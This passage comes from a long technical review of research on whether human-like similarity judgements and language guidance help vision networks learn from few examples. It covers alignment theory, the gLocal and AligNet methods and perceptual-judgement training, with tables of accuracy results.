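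Controls suggest that the content of the captions mattered. Captions with only the colour words, or with the colour words removed, helped less than full captions. When Mu and colleagues assigned captions to the wrong tasks, the benefit disappeared for birds, and accuracy on shapes fell. The shape captions helped even though they were computer-generated. They named a relation between two objects, whereas the synthetic board descriptions, which did not help, listed coordinates. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect synthetic text to work if someone builds the right abstractions into it.

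*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways of using a frozen language model with image networks. Explicit guidance adds a training objective that pushes the similarity between images in the network's representation towards the similarity between their class descriptions in the language model's representation. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a frozen block of the language model before they reach the classifier.

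| Accuracy | No language | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the training images | 79.6% | 84.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Art and cartoons, after training on TinyImageNet | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
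| Faces, with hair colour as a misleading clue | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |

Explicit guidance helped throughout, especially on TinyImageNet, while implicit guidance lowered accuracy on both full CIFAR datasets. Some of that loss may come from the implicit version's optimiser, since an ordinary network trained with it scored only 92.3% on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of guidance also made networks rely more on shape when shape and texture conflicted.

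The gains on faces are the most striking, but they are weak evidence that the network absorbed abstractions from language. The network had to tell men from women after training mostly on images of blonde women and non-blonde men. Explicit guidance compares images only through the descriptions of their classes, so with two classes the language model supplies a single number, the similarity between the two descriptions. Everything else in the objective comes from the labels. When Gowda and colleagues mismatched the descriptions, accuracy was still 68.9%, so about 70% of the gain remained. With implicit guidance, accuracy was 70.9% after they shuffled the language model's weights.

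The meaning of the descriptions seems to matter more on other tests. Mismatched descriptions lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.1%, below the network without language. On a sequence of six image styles, accuracy was 24.2% without language, 24.8% with mismatched descriptions, 26.3% with class names alone and 27.7% with full descriptions. All these tests use classes seen in training, though, so the study shows that language can reduce the number of images a network needs, but not that it helps a network learn new classes from a few examples.

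### What the abstractions cost

Someone has to supply the descriptions or the language in which programs are short. Kumar and colleagues paid $1,844 for descriptions of 500 boards, at roughly 30 to 40 cents per description. Those 500 are under 1% of the 65,536 possible boards of that size, and there are about 10³⁰ possible 10 × 10 boards. They suggest having an image-and-text model learn from a small set of human descriptions and then describe the remaining boards.

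Collecting descriptions takes less work when each one covers a whole category. Mu and colleagues got most of the benefit on birds from 20 captions per class, or 2,000 for the 100 training species, and Gowda and colleagues described classes rather than individual images. Ellis's method needs no written descriptions, but it needs people's judgements on many examples.

The main drawback of using programs is that they need a starting language, but Ellis, Wong and colleagues showed with DreamCoder that this language can be quite basic. DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from simple operations on lists and arithmetic, after first building concepts such as the sum of two vectors. It also solved all 20 introductory programming exercises from a small part of the 1959 programming language Lisp, but this took about five days on 64 processors. Bowers and colleagues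 have since made the step that finds shared functions 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast, but the search for programs still takes a lot of computation.

*From Abstraction to Action* (2026) proposes that language models build the library themselves by finding recurring patterns in example instructions, writing and checking code for them, and documenting the result. This approach still starts with a set of basic operations chosen for the task.

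## Do models that judge similarity as people do learn better from few examples?

Kumar and colleagues made their agents more human-like by training them on descriptions and programs. Networks trained without these also differ in how closely they match people, so researchers can check whether the more human-like ones need fewer examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relationship, with the most and least human-like models learning quickly and those in between learning slowly. They tested this on 491 vision models.

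### Measuring agreement

Sucholutsky and Griffiths define alignment using questions such as "Is the dog closer to the wolf than to the teapot?" A person answers by judgement. For a network, the answer is yes if the dog's point is nearer to the wolf's than to the teapot's. A set of n objects gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, so ten objects give 360.

Representational alignment is the share of these questions on which the person and the network agree. The share on which they disagree is ε, so alignment is 1 − ε. A network whose answers were unrelated to the person's would have an ε of about 0.5.

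### The teacher as a noisy channel

The theory treats learning as a game between a teacher and a student. Both know the same n objects, and each has a representation of them. The teacher then sees a new object that the student cannot see. The student has to work out where it belongs among the known objects, using only the teacher's answers to questions such as "Is it closer to the wolf than to the teapot?"

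1. Each answer tells the student on which side of a boundary the new object lies. The boundary runs midway between the two known objects. In a space of d dimensions, all the boundaries for n objects create at most about n²ᵈ regions. One yes/no answer can at best halve the number of regions that remain, so the number of answers needed grows at least in proportion to d × log n. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 known objects, d × log₂ n is about 100.
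2. The student has to interpret the answers in its own representation. If the two representations disagree on a share ε of questions, a share ε of the answers points the student to the wrong side. The theory treats this like a noisy telephone line that reverses each answer with probability ε.
3. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, which is the amount of reliable information that each answer carries:

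$$C(\varepsilon)=1-H(\varepsilon),\qquad H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

H(ε) is the amount of information it would take to say whether a given answer was reversed.

4. The student therefore needs at least 1/C(ε) times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student.

| Disagreement ε | Capacity C | Answers needed, compared with perfect alignment |
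|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | infinitely many |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

The table is symmetric because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are wrong can reverse them all, which leaves only 10% wrong. Few-shot accuracy should therefore be lowest when alignment is 0.5 and higher on both sides.

### The test on 491 models

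Sucholutsky and Griffiths used models from a public library of networks trained on ImageNet. To measure alignment, they used six sets of images with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They computed agreement on the three-object questions and two correlations between the models' and people's similarity scores for pairs of images. Spearman correlation uses only the ranking of the scores, and Pearson correlation also uses their sizes.

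The few-shot task was to classify CIFAR-100 images, given between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each of the 100 classes. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe or a small network on its representations. Better networks might score higher on everything, so the researchers computed correlations that control for ImageNet accuracy.

The five models most aligned with human similarity judgements did far better than the others at every number of examples, whichever measure of alignment was used. The five least aligned models generally did better than the five closest to the average. To test for this U-shaped pattern across all 491 models, the researchers squared each model's distance from the average alignment, and found that few-shot accuracy rose significantly with the result. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy, equivalent to a correlation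 of about 0.45.

They also tested the original ImageNet classifiers on unusual images, without any new examples. The table measures alignment by agreement on the three-object questions.

| Accuracy on | 5 most aligned | 5 nearest the average | 5 least aligned | Correlation with squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most ImageNet models | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% | 0.16 |
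| Paintings, toys, statues and similar versions of the classes | 54.3% | 41.8% | 50.2% | 0.18 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% | 0.18 |

All three correlations are statistically significant but small, each explaining only about 3% of the variation. The gaps between the groups look much larger partly because they are not adjusted for ImageNet accuracy, which on its own correlated with these scores at 0.81 to 0.86.

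The theory also predicts that robustness to adversarial images rises steadily with alignment. Yet the least aligned models did better than those of average alignment on photographs chosen to fool networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that counting classification errors is too crude a measure of disagreement with people.

The link between alignment and few-shot learning weakened on pictures less like those used to measure alignment. It was weaker on greyscale pictures of clothing than on CIFAR-100, and weaker still on handwritten digits. This again fits Wolpert's view of bias.

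### Is the bottom of the U in the right place?

The theory puts the lowest point of the U at ε = 0.5, but the test measured distance from the average model. These two reference points are the same only if the average model agrees with people no more often than chance.

Real models usually agree with people more often than that. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) measured this with odd-one-out triplets, in which people saw three images and picked the one least like the other two. Chance agreement is 33.3%, and the best possible score is about 67%, because people often disagree with each other. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet agreed with people 37.0% of the time, AlexNet 50.5%, and a very large transformer trained on about three billion images 53.9%.

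These scores give a rough estimate of ε. Suppose a person picks the candelabra as the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra. That choice implies that the cat is closer to the dog than to the candelabra, and that the dog is closer to the cat than to the candelabra. A network that also picks the candelabra agrees with both comparisons. A network that picks the cat or the dog contradicts one and leaves the other undetermined, which counts as half a disagreement on average, for a total of 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. If the network matches people on a share p of triplets, ε is therefore about 0.75 × (1 − p).

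By this estimate, ε is 0.47 for the weakest of the three networks and 0.35 for the strongest. Both are below 0.5, where the theory predicts that more alignment always helps. It also predicts that the weakest network would need roughly 400 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student, and the strongest about 15 times as many.

If the 491 models also lie on this side, the theory predicts that the least aligned ones should do worst, so it cannot explain why they beat the average ones. The evidence that the 491 models lie there is indirect, because Muttenthaler and colleagues used different images and partly different networks. The strongest correlations in the 491-model study also came from Pearson correlation, which the theory does not cover.

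Very low alignment is also hard to achieve for geometric reasons. As the coati and numbat example showed, the average squared distance between members of two different categories equals the average squared distance between members of the same category, averaged over both categories, plus the squared distance between the categories' centres. By this measure, members of different categories cannot be closer together on average than members of the same one. So a network could not consistently reverse people's judgement that two dogs are more alike than a dog and a teapot.

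A few families of models may account for much of the left side of the U. All the BEiT models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy. Their representations may be useful but organised differently from people's.

### Can a student know that the answers are reversed?

A student gains from very low alignment only if it reverses the teacher's answers. In the game, it could learn to do this by comparing the teacher's answers about familiar objects with its own. In the CIFAR-100 test, however, the networks received only class labels. With a reversed representation, a prototype classifier would tend to choose the wrong class. A linear probe could learn a different rule, but would have to use some of its few examples to do so.

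Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, set up a controlled version of the game. The teacher and the student each saw the same items arranged on a grid, and the researchers changed the alignment by swapping items on one of the two grids. The teacher revealed one labelled item per class, and the researchers controlled how many of the teacher's labels were wrong. Simulated students then gave every other item the label of the nearest revealed item.

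As long as the rate of wrong labels was not too high, more alignment was always better at any given rate, so there was no U-shape. An experiment with 480 people gave broadly similar results. A teacher with no wrong labels and an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one with 40% wrong labels and an alignment of 0.8. The students had no information about the teacher's reliability, so they had no reason to reverse what they were told. Alignment in this experiment depended on how far apart the swapped items were, so even its lowest values may not correspond to reversed answers in the theory's sense.

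The results for people were less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. Many participants seemed not to expect columns, and some labelled the grid in other patterns, such as tilings. Their own biases affected the results, as did their alignment with the teacher.

The theory also assumes that disagreements are random. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people poorly on sports equipment and objects related to royalty. A student with this pattern would learn a new animal more easily than a new piece of sports equipment, and a single average ε would describe neither case well.

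### From similarity answers to class labels

The theory counts answers about similarity, while few-shot learners receive class labels. Sucholutsky and Griffiths connect the two through an earlier analysis, *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022). It assumes that each class has a single centre. The label "leopard" then implies that a photograph is closer to the leopard centre than to any other centre, and that the leopard centre is closer to this photograph than to photographs of other classes. With n labels spread evenly over k classes, the number of such answers is

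$$n(k-1)+n^2\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

One photograph from each of 100 classes gives 19,800 answers, and five from each give 297,000. A student that needs 15 times as many answers may therefore need only five times as many labels. Many of the answers also overlap, since some follow from others.

The same analysis treats noise differently, assuming that when a share ε of the answers is reversed, the remaining share 1 − ε is still useful. At ε = 0.1 this leaves 90% of the information, compared with 53% under the channel formula. The information keeps falling as ε rises towards 1, so this version of the theory predicts no U-shape.

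Another gap is that the theory gives only the minimum number of answers a student needs. A student with a lower minimum may still need more answers in practice than another student, because neither has to learn as efficiently as the theory allows.

Class labels may also depend on a different part of the representation than similarity judgments do. A network can group leopards in one compact cloud and teapots in another, yet differ from people's judgments of whether a leopard is more like a teapot or a crab. Such differences lower its alignment, but in Sorscher and colleagues' formula they matter only if they change the distances or the overlap between the clouds. This may be why some models with low alignment learn well from few examples.

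### Sufficient but not necessary?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning well from limited data. The BEiT models are good evidence that alignment is not necessary, but the evidence that it is often sufficient is weaker because the study compares existing models without changing their alignment.

Controlling for ImageNet accuracy removes one alternative explanation, but others remain. The researchers observed that training a network to imitate another's outputs and pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet each tended to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy. Either could produce a correlation even if alignment itself had no effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise found that a network's training data and objective strongly affected its alignment, while its size and architecture had almost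 no effect. Alignment was nearly unrelated to ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.099.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also advise against aiming for human alignment on problems such as protein folding, where human representations are of little use. They suggest that it may be better to avoid alignment when high alignment is impractical. That suggestion depends on the left side of the U, the least secure part of the result. Even so, the review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) cites the finding as an example of how higher alignment does not always improve performance.

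### Later studies of robustness and learning

Later work on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool a network, found a weaker connection with alignment. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks of similarity to people and brains and of ordinary task performance. Average alignment was only weakly correlated with robustness, although benchmarks of sensitivity to texture or shape predicted it well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) covers 17 of the most robust networks available and reports no significant relationship between how often a network agreed with people and its size, accuracy or robustness. With only 17 networks, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

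*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and networks learn. In one task, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured gifts, based on a hidden rule about how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In another, 82 different people learned which of two pictures would earn more points. The researchers trained simple linear learners on the representations of 86 pretrained networks, using the same images and feedback in the same order, and measured how well these learners predicted each person's next choice.

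All but one of the 86 networks did better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Networks that agreed with people on odd-one-out triplets also tended to predict people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.54. This is partly because the researchers derived the hidden rules from people's answers to such triplets. When agreement was measured on a separate set of similarity judgements, the correlation was 0.35. Networks that relied on the same parts of an image as people tended to predict their choices less well, with a correlation of −0.48, so a network can resemble people in one respect and not in another.

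In the same study, networks that separated the object classes better, and whose representations were closer to the features behind the rules, predicted people's choices better. These correlations need caution, because they did not hold in a controlled comparison of networks trained on the same images with different objectives. Networks trained with captions predicted people better and learned the tasks better than those trained on images alone, even though the image-only networks separated the classes better and had representations closer to those features.

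A model that predicts people's choices also won't necessarily learn as fast as they do. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) compared how people and networks learned categories of unfamiliar 3D objects under similar conditions. The networks needed no more data than people, but took longer to generalise to new images.

Training a model to learn from few examples may also make its representations more like people's. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on thousands of small tasks, such as recognising fabric items or small animals, in which it had to work out the rule from a short sequence of images and feedback. Its first layer linearly transformed the representations from a frozen image network, and the researchers tested the transformed representations against human data not used in training.

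For all four image networks tested, the transformed representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the originals. They also did better than representations from a model that trained on the same tasks but did not have to infer the rule each time. This suggests that pressure to learn from few examples can itself make representations more human-like, so a correlation between human-like representations and fast learning does not mean that the first causes the second. People did have some indirect influence on the training, because the tasks came from the features of a CLIP model, which had learned from captions people wrote.

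*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that fine-tuning models towards human similarity judgements raised their accuracy with one and ten examples per class on most datasets tested.

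## Does reshaping a network's representations towards human judgements improve transfer?

The studies in the last section mostly compared existing networks, so a network's training could have produced both its human-like similarities and its fast learning. A better test is to take one network, move its representations towards human judgements, and compare how well it learns new tasks before and after. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues ran this test in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), using a method they call the gLocal transform.

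Their human data came from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 different objects. In total, 12,340 people gave 4.70 million odd-one-out answers to triplets drawn at random from these photographs. By picking the odd one out, a person also picks the two images that are most alike. A network gives each pair of images in a triplet a similarity S, and a formula called a softmax turns the three similarities into the probability that the network would pick a given pair:

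$$p(\text{cat, dog})=\frac{e^{S_{\text{cat, dog}}}}{e^{S_{\text{cat, dog}}}+e^{S_{\text{cat, candelabra}}}+e^{S_{\text{dog, candelabra}}}}$$

If the similarities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 2.23, 1.35 and 1.22, and the probability is 2.23/4.80 = 0.46. The network is most likely to pair the cat with the dog, but only by a modest margin.

The network itself stays frozen. The transform replaces each representation x with Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b a list of constants, and training adjusts only W and b to minimise

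$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\lVert W-cI\rVert^2$$

- **L_global** rewards agreement with people. It is the average of −log p over the pairs that people chose. In the example, it is 0.77 if people paired the cat with the dog, and 1.37 if they chose the pair with a similarity of 0.2.
- **L_local** protects the network's existing neighbourhoods. For each ImageNet image, a softmax turns its similarities to all other images into probabilities, once before the transform and once after, and the loss grows as the two sets diverge. The nearest images have the highest probabilities, so they matter most.
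- **The last term** pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix I, where c is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. A matrix of that kind only enlarges or shrinks the whole space, which leaves the arrangement of the points unchanged.

The researchers chose α and λ by how well the reshaped representations matched human answers to triplets, rather than by performance on the few-shot tests. For two CLIP models the best α was 0.1, which weights agreement with human answers nine times as heavily as the local loss.

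### Why alignment alone did harm

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared gLocal with a simpler "naive" transform, which keeps L_global and adds only a penalty on large weights. The table gives results for a large CLIP model trained by OpenAI. Few-shot accuracy is an average over six tests with five labelled images per class. In anomaly detection, the task is to flag images that do not belong to a class, given images of that class. The anomaly detection score is the chance that a random outsider is rated more anomalous than a random member, so guessing gives 50%.

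| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on triplets | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The two transforms matched human judgements on THINGS triplets equally well, but one lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points and the other raised it by two. Agreement on these triplets therefore does not determine few-shot accuracy.

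The difference comes from details that the triplets leave out. THINGS has one photograph per object, and three random objects are usually unrelated, such as a dog, a spoon and a lorry. People's answers therefore mostly reflect broad categories such as animal or food, and training a transform only on them does not encourage it to preserve the differences between breeds of dog. After the naive transform, an ImageNet image kept the same nearest neighbour in only 12.2% of cases, compared with 76.3% for gLocal. Without L_local, but with the pull towards the identity matrix, the figure was 73.7%, so most of the protection comes from that pull.

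Among the pairs of objects that moved most, a cat was slightly closer to a traffic light in the original CLIP space (a distance of 0.29) than an otter was to a warthog (0.31). The naive transform corrected the order but went much too far, with distances of 1.38 and 0.006, which left little to distinguish an otter from a warthog. With gLocal, the distances were 0.98 and 0.38.

A linear transform affects a few-shot linear probe because the probe is penalised for large weights. Without that penalty, the probe could undo the transform by choosing different weights. If W doubles the spread of the points in some direction, the probe needs only half the weight to use that direction and incurs a quarter of the penalty. The transform therefore gently biases the probe towards the distinctions people care about. A probe with plenty of labels can overcome this bias, but one with five labels per class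 largely follows it.

### Broad categories gained most

The gains from gLocal depended on the kind of class. Entity-13 and Entity-30 sort ImageNet photographs into 13 and 30 broad groups. The learner gets five labelled images per group and is tested on subtypes absent from those images. The table compares OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images.

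| Five-shot accuracy | OpenAI, original | OpenAI, gLocal | LAION-2B, original | LAION-2B, gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 65.3% | 71.9% | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| Entity-30 | 66.9% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad groups | 67.0% | 68.5% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Scenes | 69.9% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 72.2% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Textures | 62.8% | 63.3% | 69.5% | 68.4% |

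Broad groups gained up to 6.6 points, while narrow classes and textures gained less than one point or lost a little. This makes sense, because a learner that has seen only a few dogs needs a representation that groups dogs together to recognise an unfamiliar breed. Anomaly detection showed the same pattern. When the normal class was a broad CIFAR-100 group and the test images came from unseen subtypes, the OpenAI model's score rose from 73.7% to 87.1%.

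The transform helped much less with networks trained only to classify ImageNet, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. They improved on the two Entity tests but not consistently elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects. A linear transform can emphasise distinctions already present in a representation but cannot add new ones.

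They also trained the transform on deliberately wrong answers, where the odd one out was always an object the person had not chosen. This either left the representation unchanged or substantially reduced performance, so the content of the judgements matters. But the control does not show that the structure has to come from human similarity judgements, since a dictionary's hierarchy of categories might have worked just as well.

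### AligNet: spreading a few judgements over many images

THINGS contains millions of human judgements but few images. Fine-tuning whole networks directly on its triplets nearly always lowered their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) describes AligNet, a four-stage method that overcame this problem.

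1. **Fit a teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, a Google model that learned from images and captions. A linear transform, similar to gLocal's but without the local loss, fits it to the THINGS data. The target is an estimated probability for each of the three possible answers, so it also captures how much people disagree. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the best possible score of about 67%.
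2. **Choose triplets.** The teacher represents 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and a standard algorithm sorts them into 500 clusters. Each triplet takes two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. **Label them.** The teacher's softmax gives three probabilities for each of ten million triplets.
4. **Train the students.** Other pretrained networks adjust their weights until their own probabilities match the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from their starting weights.

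The probabilities in the third stage, known as soft labels, contain more information than the choice alone. A teacher might give 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25 for one triplet and 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for another. The odd one out could be in the same position in both, but the student also learns from the soft labels that the choice is less certain for the first triplet.

### Agreement at three levels

The researchers collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, to measure the result. It covers three kinds of image triplet: three images from different categories (coarse), three from the same category (fine), and two from one category and one from another (class boundary). The dataset includes answers from 473 people, and five people judged each triplet.

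The human benchmark is how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others who saw the same triplet. The researchers scored networks against the majority answer too. A network can exceed the human benchmark because a majority smooths out individual quirks. The table gives the range over seven student networks, including a version of the method whose teacher never saw any human judgements.

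| Agreement with the majority | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| Students before training | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| Students of the unaligned teacher | 49–59% | 55–60% | 88–93% |
| Students of the human-aligned teacher | 66–69% | 59–63% | 93–94% |

Human judgements made by far the most difference at the coarse level. Before training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed them near other animals. At the fine level, most of the improvement came from copying the teacher, and DINOv1 started and ended at 62.9%.

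The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. Before training, a network's uncertainty on coarse triplets was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer them. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5.

Learning from language provides some of this structure, but less than the students' training does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025 that handles both images and text, scored 61.3% on coarse triplets, which was higher than all of the students before training but lower than all of them after it.

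### One-shot learning and unfamiliar subtypes

To test transfer, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe on one labelled image per class. AligNet training raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of four networks and ten datasets. The largest gain they highlight is for DINOv2 on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose to 2.7 times its former level. The overall improvement was statistically significant, although the 40 combinations are not independent tests because they share networks and datasets.

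Eight combinations did not improve, and AligNet's other results suggest two likely reasons. First, a strong network has less to learn from the teacher. SigLIP2, which is newer and better than the teacher's family of models, gained less than SigLIP in few-shot tests, and its gains on altered versions of ImageNet were negligible or negative. Second, some images are hard to classify for reasons that have little to do with which objects are alike. On average, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on blurred or noisy images and by 1.4 on drawings and sculptures, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both.

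The most consistent gains came on the four BREEDS tests, which include the two Entity tests, and every network improved on all four. In these tests, a probe might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet also raised every network's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

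The BREEDS result is less impressive than it first appears, because BREEDS regroups ImageNet categories and AligNet draws its triplets from the whole ImageNet training set. The students had therefore very probably learned to place poodles near other dogs before the probe was trained, so the test breeds were new only to the probe. The gLocal results on the Entity tests are cleaner evidence, because that method took its information about similarity from THINGS photographs and used ImageNet only to preserve what the network had already learned.

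### How much of the gain comes from people?

Students in AligNet learn from both human judgements and the knowledge of a large, well-trained teacher. A version with an unaligned teacher separates their effects by repeating the procedure without the human judgements. In one-shot tests, students of the human-aligned teacher outperformed students of the unaligned teacher in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but much smaller than either group's improvement over the original networks. Most of the one-shot gain therefore came from copying the teacher, and human judgements added a small, fairly reliable improvement.

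The THINGS triplets contain little information about breeds, so the 2.7-fold gain on Pets, one of the largest, more likely came from a teacher trained on a vast number of captioned photographs.

Other controls show which parts of the procedure matter.

- Triplets drawn at random gave consistently and substantially worse one-shot results than triplets built from clusters. Using ImageNet's own labels to choose them worked as well as clustering, so the benefit comes from pairing two related images with an unrelated one.
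- A network with random starting weights, trained only on AligNet's triplets, did about as well as pretrained networks on two of the BREEDS tests and slightly worse on the other two. On one-shot ImageNet it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. The triplets seem to teach broad categories well and finer distinctions poorly.
- The teacher itself improved on BREEDS when it went through the same fine-tuning. That gain cannot come from copying a stronger model. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* treats it as a sign that the human part matters more on these tests, though the choice of triplets could also have contributed.
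- Larger students gained more. With ten labelled images per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for a network with 22 million weights and by 8.3 points for one with 305 million.

Pretraining still matters far more than this adjustment. On ImageNet-A, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet scored 15.2% after AligNet, while a SigLIP model of similar size scored 37%.

### Judgements about pose, layout and number

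People also judge images by how they look, apart from what they show. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used such judgements from the NIGHTS dataset. Each of its 20,000 triplets has a computer-generated reference image and two variations on it, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The three images show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. NIGHTS keeps only triplets whose six to ten raters all agreed.

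The training loss for a triplet is

$$\max(0,\;0.05-\text{gap})$$

where the gap is the distance from the reference to the rejected image minus the distance to the preferred one. With distances of 0.30 and 0.28, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet no longer affects training. Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned five vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, and a combination of three models, then tested them on a wide range of tasks.

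| Task | After training on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | better in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Finding the same garment in other photographs | better for all six networks |
| Marking which pixels belong to which object | better in 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth | better in 27 of 36 |
| Classifying ordinary photographs (seven datasets) | worse in 35 of 42 |

Garments showed a large gain, with CLIP's first answer right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%. Classification showed substantial losses, with DINOv2's accuracy on Pets falling from 95.9% to 89.7%. Two dogs of different breeds in the same pose count as similar in NIGHTS, so training pulls their representations together, although a classifier needs to separate them. Results on satellite and medical images were mixed, and most changed by about two points or less.

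These classification tests used each dataset's full training set, so they do not measure few-shot learning. In an experiment closer to few-shot learning, a vision network found the three labelled images most similar to each new image, and the researchers put these in the prompt of OpenFlamingo, a model that reads images and text. On four datasets, including eye scans and house numbers, OpenFlamingo classified images more accurately with examples chosen by the NIGHTS-trained networks. A second model showed the same improvement. The human judgements improved the choice of examples without changing the models that learned from those examples.

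To check that the gains did not come from extra training alone, Sundaram and colleagues replaced NIGHTS with the same number of triplets from other sources. Triplets built from ImageNet labels and judgements of small image patches with blur or compression made little difference to counting and garment search. Triplets from THINGS made both tasks worse. Too much training on NIGHTS also reduced the gain in garment search, which improved quickly but declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its starting level.

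### Which judgements suit which tasks

Aligning networks with THINGS judgements improved performance on broad categories with the gLocal method, but worsened counting in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment. Aligning them with NIGHTS judgements had nearly the opposite effects. People judge similarity in several ways, each suited to different tasks, so knowing that a representation is "more human-like" is not enough to predict how well it will transfer.

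The case for using human judgements is strongest when a task has broad classes and its test items belong to unfamiliar subtypes. On such tasks, gLocal improved OpenAI's large CLIP model by three to seven points with five examples per class, using judgements of fewer than 2,000 photographs. The case is weak for narrow classes, where gLocal's gains were around a point or negative and AligNet's larger gains came mainly from the teacher. Judgements about appearance help a system count or match objects but make it worse at classifying photographs.

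How the judgements are added matters as much as where they come from. THINGS answers damaged networks in direct fine-tuning and in the naive transform, but helped when something protected the existing representation. Adding judgements before the main pretraining may avoid the damage. *Beginning With You* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP image network on NIGHTS before pretraining it on images and captions. It reports better accuracy on 29 classification tests that use only class names, the kind of task on which training on NIGHTS last had reduced accuracy. The later pretraining may restore the distinctions between classes that NIGHTS blurs.

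Some applications need human-like representations for their own sake. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that human-aligned models make it easier to work out from brain signals which image a person is viewing, which makes sense because the signals come from people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that vision models whose coarse similarities matched people's tended to have features that were easier for people to interpret, but agreement on fine visual detail was not linked to interpretability. This correlation across models is not evidence about transfer.

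AligNet's experiments cover only vision, but its researchers expect a similar weakness in language models, because training to predict the next word mostly rewards a model for choosing among likely candidates and gives it little reason to organise the unlikely ones. If they are right, a language model might separate close alternatives well but represent the relations between distant concepts poorly, as the vision networks did before AligNet's training.

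## What do the ARC puzzles show about priors, pretraining and search?

AligNet passed human preferences to networks already trained on millions of images. The ARC puzzles, which Do and colleagues used to infer people's priors, allow a broader comparison because researchers have attempted the same puzzles with search programs, tiny networks and the largest language models.

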